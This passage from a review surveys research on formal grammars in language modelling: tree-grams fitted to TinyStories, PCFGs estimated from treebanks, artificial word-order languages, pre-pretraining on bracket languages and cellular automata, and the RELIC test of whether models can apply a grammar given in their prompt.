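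The experiment supports the idea that the models convert each language into something shared and then back, but it doesn't show that the shared part is a tree. The same results could arise with two languages that have no phrases, only sequences of words that each stand for a hidden concept. A network that translated these words into concepts, predicted the next concept and turned it back into a word could also have its most similar activations in the middle, and subtracting older information could also help. Doshi and colleagues assume a hierarchy from the start. A comparison with two languages without phrases would show how much of the match depends on the hierarchy.

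They also found that similarity only partly explains how skills transfer between languages. Two networks can arrange sentences in the same pattern but in different directions, like two copies of a map with one turned sideways. A linear probe trained on one language then fails on the other. In the artificial languages, probes worked across languages only if some training sentences mixed the two, however much unmixed text the network saw. Halving the rate of mixing doubled the training data required, because the network could learn the connection only from mixed sentences.

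### Trees fitted to real text

Researchers can build a tree into a model and test how well it predicts real text, rather than starting from an artificial grammar. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) does this with "tree-grams", which predict a token from the previous n − 1 tokens. A tree-gram starts with a vector for each token and combines neighbouring vectors, mostly in pairs, until it reaches the top of the tree. A second pass goes back down to the token being predicted. For n = 32, the tree has only five levels. The model learns from the text what the hidden nodes stand for.

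Das and colleagues trained tree-grams on 529 million tokens of TinyStories and compared their entropy estimates with those from transformers and Mamba. The tree-grams matched these estimates up to about n = 8. Simple counting is already unreliable at that length, since 60% of eight-token sequences in the training text occur only once. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better, even with the same number of parameters and training steps. Larger vectors narrowed the gap. The researchers note that the gap might only reflect poor training methods for tree-grams, so it doesn't prove that trees are inadequate for longer stretches of text.

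The match at short lengths also doesn't show that a tree is necessary, since transformers reach the same loss without one. A tree isn't sufficient by itself either. Das and colleagues tested an older model based on a balanced binary tree, with the same number of parameters, and from n = 8 onward it did little better than a model that ignores context. Tree-grams also contain several components borrowed from transformers, such as small fully connected networks. When the researchers removed these networks and used the parameters elsewhere, the loss of a 32-token tree-gram rose from 1.85 to 1.97.

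The shape of the tree made much less difference. Seven shapes reached nearly the same loss, differing mainly in the last few positions. In another experiment, a tree-gram could choose among 36,720 shapes for each sequence. It came to rely on a small fraction of them, but which ones depended on the random seed. If the trees corresponded to English phrases, we would expect different runs to settle on similar shapes.

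There is reason to doubt that the branches of a fixed-shape tree-gram correspond to phrases, because a token's place in the tree depends on its distance from the token being predicted. When the model moves on by one token, words that were combined first may end up in different branches, although the phrases in the sentence haven't changed. Das and colleagues treat the trees as part of the architecture and draw no linguistic conclusions from them.

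Tree-grams may be more useful as generators of training text. Like a PCFG, a tree-gram gives the exact probability of every next token, so its text has a known entropy floor, but its statistics come from real stories. Das and colleagues trained transformers on text from one tree-gram and then on text from another. The gap between the final loss and the entropy floor depended mostly on the second text. Its entropy had the largest effect, but among texts with similar entropy, those with longer-range correlations were consistently harder to learn. This is consistent with the theory of usable context, although the formula the researchers fitted to these results has four adjustable parameters and no derivation.

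## Grammars fitted to English, used for pretraining, and put in prompts

A grammar fitted to parsed English, unlike a tree-gram, has symbols for noun phrases and verb phrases, so researchers can use it to measure how much of English such rules capture. They can also test whether training a network on a formal language first helps it learn English, or whether a model trained on ordinary text can apply a new grammar given in its prompt. They can't answer any of these questions by training a network only on an invented grammar.

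### Estimating a grammar from parsed English

A treebank supplies the parse trees, so researchers can estimate a PCFG from it by counting how often each rule is used. In the Penn Treebank, about 6% of noun phrases are single pronouns, so the rule that turns a noun phrase into a pronoun gets a probability of about 0.06.

Pronouns make up about 21% of the noun phrases directly under a sentence symbol, which are mostly subjects, but only about 4% of those directly under a verb phrase, which are mostly objects. A grammar with a single noun-phrase symbol has to use the overall average of 6% for both, so it generates too few sentences with pronoun subjects, such as "she saw the dog".

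A simple PCFG also can't represent that dogs are more likely to bark than cats are, as Jumelet and Zuidema point out in *Transparency at the Source* (2023).

More specific symbols recover some of this information. For example, a grammar with separate symbols for subjects and objects can give each its own probability of being a pronoun. In 2003, Dan Klein and Christopher Manning chose such distinctions by hand and raised the F1 parsing score on sentences of up to 40 words from about 73, for a plain treebank grammar, to about 86. Slav Petrov and colleagues automated the process in 2006 and reached about 90. Their method splits each symbol in two, re-estimates the probabilities, and merges the halves again if keeping them apart barely improves the fit. Without merging, the grammar would soon have too many rules for the data. If every symbol splits in two, a rule that turns one symbol into two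 others becomes eight rules, which have to share the same examples.

### Networks trained on text from a fitted grammar

Jumelet and Zuidema applied this method to 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. Five rounds of splitting could have turned the original 96 hidden symbols into 3,072, but merging left 718. The grammar has a vocabulary of about 54,000 words and 2.5 million rules, most of which introduce single words. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences and trained small transformers on them.

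They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the lowest possible perplexity. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the original sentences.

| Task and network | Lowest possible on the grammar's text | Network on the grammar's text | Network on the original sentences |
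|---|---|---|---|
| Next token (GPT-2) | 183.1 | 192.8 | 115.0 |
| Masked token (DeBERTa) | 63.9 | 71.1 | 41.1 |

On the grammar's text, GPT-2's loss is only 0.05 nats above the entropy floor, and DeBERTa's is 0.11 nats above it. But GPT-2's loss on the original sentences was 0.47 nats below the floor for the grammar's text, even though it had far fewer sentences to learn from. The original sentences must therefore contain a lot of predictable structure that the grammar doesn't reproduce. This 0.47-nat gap is about nine times as large as GPT-2's error in learning the grammar. These figures are approximate because the calculation was slow, and the researchers based the next-token floor on only 1,100 tokens.

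Allen-Zhu and Li found a treebank grammar easy to learn, but this one has a much larger vocabulary, and networks with more layers came closer to its floor. The masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 training sentences, while the next-token models kept improving and ended closer to their floor.

Jumelet and Zuidema also trained a probe to identify each word's part of speech from DeBERTa's activations. It was right about 90% of the time on words it had not been trained on. The probe did worse where DeBERTa's predictions were further from the grammar's probabilities, and they conclude that a network must represent parts of speech to predict well. That is plausible, but the probe also did worse on words that were improbable under the grammar. Such words could make both predicting the word and identifying its part of speech harder, without one depending on the other.

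### Changing only the word order

A fitted grammar reproduces many features of English at once, so it can't show which of those features make a language easy or hard to learn. Comparing networks trained on English and Japanese doesn't help much either, because the two languages differ in far more than word order.

White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, wrote a small PCFG with invented words and six switches. Each switch reverses the order within one kind of phrase, such as a verb and its object or a noun and its adjective, so the six switches define 64 languages. If the words were English, the settings closest to English would give "the small cat eats the mouse", and those closest to Japanese would give "the small cat the mouse eats".

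The researchers generated one set of sentences and reordered it for each language. *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (2024) explains that the reordered sentences keep the same probabilities, so differences in difficulty must come from the network.

LSTMs reached almost the same perplexity on all 64 languages. Transformers did considerably worse on some word orders than on others, but the orders they did better on did not match those common among human languages. They did about as well on object-verb-subject order, which is very rare, as on subject-object-verb order, which is the most common.

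Each network trained on only 8,000 sentences, so these preferences may not persist with more data. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) found that starting training with simpler sentences substantially changed a network's apparent preferences. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) extends the design to 192 artificial languages, adds tests on natural ones, and concludes in its subtitle that "data shapes word order preferences".

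Results also depend on the kind of test. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) uses 96 artificial languages to compare networks on sentences longer than those in training. Simple recurrent networks did best on the word orders that are common among human languages, while transformers showed the weakest match between performance and how common an order is. White and Cotterell's results therefore describe transformers under one set of training conditions and don't establish a fixed property of the architecture.

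### Training on brackets before English

A network that has learned an invented grammar may not have learned anything useful for English. To test this, researchers train a network briefly on a formal language and then on ordinary text, a method called pre-pretraining.

In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained LSTMs on music, computer code or brackets, then retrained only the word vectors on a human language. All three kinds of data helped. Brackets that came in pairs but did not nest helped as much as nested ones, which suggested that nesting might not be the important feature. In 2023, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that transformers benefited more from brackets that could cross than from strictly nested ones.

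Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, asked why crossing brackets work so well. They proposed that a useful language should have hierarchical structure but be simple enough for a transformer to learn and generalise to longer strings. They tested for simplicity using C-RASP, a restricted programming language based on counting. If a C-RASP program can define a language, some transformer can recognise it.

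| Formal language | Example | Context-free? | Definable in C-RASP? | Effect on English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | ((())) | yes | yes | lower |
| 64 types, nested | ([{}]) | yes | no | lower |
| 64 types, crossing allowed | ([{])} | no | yes | lowest |
| A string and its copy | 123123 | no | no | higher |

Crossing brackets are easier than nested ones in one respect, because a separate counter for each type is enough to check that every bracket closes. With nested brackets of several types, the network must also track which bracket opened last.

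The main experiments used networks with 160 million parameters, trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Pretraining on crossing brackets helped most when it lasted 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens. Longer pretraining reduced the benefit and eventually made the networks worse at English.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Training first on random strings raised the final loss, so the benefit doesn't come from extra training on any data at all. Training first on the same amount of additional web text helped less than training first on brackets. The researchers also generated strings that matched the brackets' frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but didn't require every bracket to close. These helped less than real brackets, so short-range statistics can't explain the whole effect.

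A network with one billion parameters, trained only on web text, reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens. The same network trained first on crossing brackets reached that loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, which is 33% fewer. But this was a single run, and it used fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, while efficient training usually uses about 20.

### Do the same attention heads do the work?

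Hu and colleagues also checked whether the network reused what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket stage, they searched for the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the other half of the heads. The remaining network predicted English much better than networks that kept a random half of the heads, or only the heads that had mattered less for brackets.

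This shows that the heads that handled brackets were later important for English, but it doesn't show that their role was syntactic, because they could also help find and copy earlier words.

The researchers also tested the network on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and counted how often it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Pretraining on any of the four formal languages raised this score. Even the copying language did so, although it made the network worse at predicting English, so better grammatical judgements don't always come with lower loss.

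### Larger models and other languages

Four studies from 2026 found savings with other kinds of artificial data or in larger models. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues first trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on formal languages and the output of simple algorithms. The models then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual data for English, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a richer bracketed language with features such as agreement, and cites one trial with a 35% saving as an example.

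*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) is the largest replication. It trained models of 500 million, one billion and three billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four text collections. In nine of the 12 combinations of model size and text collection, pre-pretraining on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by at least 0.6 percentage points. With longer training, a three-billion-parameter model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while one without brackets scored only 62.0 after 84 billion, so the model with brackets needed at least a quarter fewer tokens to reach the same score. A seven-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on average.

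But the benefit is unreliable in small models. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested every combination of six European languages, four bracket languages and two tokenisers, with three random seeds each. For the smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations improved with every seed, six got worse with every seed and 22 gave mixed results. If each run were equally likely to help or hurt, about six combinations would improve with every seed and about six would get worse with every seed. So bracket languages probably help on average, but a single run can easily give the wrong impression.

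English benefited most consistently, in seven of its eight combinations. The tokeniser also made a large difference. With Llama's, 15 of 24 combinations improved every time, and with Gemma's, five did. The researchers wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, which may have made it harder for the network to match pairs. They had expected crossing brackets to help most with languages whose grammatical links often cross, but found no such pattern.

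### Grammar or retrieval?

The benefit of pretraining on brackets may not come from their grammar, since data without nested phrases also helps. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict sequences of grids of cells, where a small random network determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. This reduced perplexity on later text by up to 6% in models of up to three billion parameters, and it worked better than training on the same amount of nested brackets or natural text.

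Yamaguchi and colleagues compared this task with others in their three-billion-parameter models. The table shows average changes relative to models trained only on ordinary text. In the retrieval test, the text repeats an earlier list of nouns, and a lower loss means the model predicts the repeated list better.

| Early training task | General benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss on repeated lists |
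|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Richer bracketed language | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicate tokens | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The researchers conclude that the useful skill is long-range retrieval. The network has to find a particular earlier position to predict a closing bracket or the next state of a cell, whereas removing duplicates only requires it to track which tokens have already appeared.

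The argument for retrieval over grammar depends on how consistent the improvements were, not on the averages in the table, because both scores rise and fall with the benchmarks. Crossing brackets reduced the retrieval loss in all 12 combinations of model size and text, and in seven of them by more than the loss usually fluctuated during training. BLiMP scores improved by more than their usual fluctuation only once, but they fluctuated a lot, which could hide a small real gain.

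Retrieval doesn't fully explain the results either. On one text collection, the three-billion-parameter model got better at retrieval without improving on the benchmarks. On another, after 100 billion tokens, it had gained 1.6 points on the benchmarks but was slightly worse at retrieval. Cellular automata provide stronger evidence, since a network trained on them can get a similar benefit without learning any grammar. Hu and colleagues' saving in tokens therefore doesn't establish that English and brackets have a common syntax.

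### A grammar in the prompt

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a finished language model can apply a grammar it has never seen, which pre-pretraining can't show. It put a grammar and a string in a prompt and asked the model whether the grammar generates the string. It used 200 random grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules that produce two hidden symbols and fewer than 500 that produce a token. The strings had up to 50 tokens. Strings outside the language were random sequences of the grammar's tokens, which are easier to reject than near misses.

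The researchers tested eight models in spring 2025. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 70.4%, when guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Three small open-weight models did no better than chance.

Most models handled small grammars and short strings well. Accuracy fell quickly as strings grew, with the turning point between 5 and 15 tokens depending on the model. When the grammar had close to 500 two-symbol rules, every model scored at or below chance.

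A correct method has to do far more work on longer strings. With 500 two-symbol rules, the yes-or-no version of the inside algorithm needs about 10,000 rule checks for a string of five tokens and about ten million for a string of 50. A computer program can do this almost instantly, but a model that writes out its reasoning would have to find a way to skip most of the checks.

Instead, the amount the models wrote peaked at about a tenth of the permitted length and then fell as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, these models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly relied on features that don't determine whether the grammar generates the string, such as its length or how many rules produce a particular token. One model rejected a string for lacking a token that did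 not appear in the grammar.

OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers could measure only its length. The length also peaked early and then fell, so they infer that these models made the same switch to guessing. That inference is reasonable, but less certain than the finding for the models whose reasoning they could read.

Fine-tuning two small Gemma models on the correct answers did not improve their accuracy. This fits the proofs about fixed-depth networks that answer without intermediate steps. The researchers suggest training on complete derivations instead.

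All of these models are now out of date, so their scores don't show the limits of current ones. *RELIC* includes a way to make harder tests from near misses, which would suit stronger models. A model that can run code could also write a parser instead of solving the problem itself, so it would be useful to test it with and without code execution.

More recent work suggests that longer reasoning isn't enough by itself to make models accurate. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* reports that accuracy fell sharply as inputs got longer in every model it covers. Some models produced very long reasoning that repeated the same failed steps, while o3 produced a moderate amount and was more accurate.

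Developers can now train models directly on such problems. *Reasoning Core* (2025), a collection of reinforcement learning tasks, includes writing parse trees for new grammars and deciding whether a string has no parse, one parse or several. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, models that did well on grammars also tended to do well on general reasoning tests. That relationship may weaken if future models are trained on grammar problems, since a higher score could then come from that specific training.
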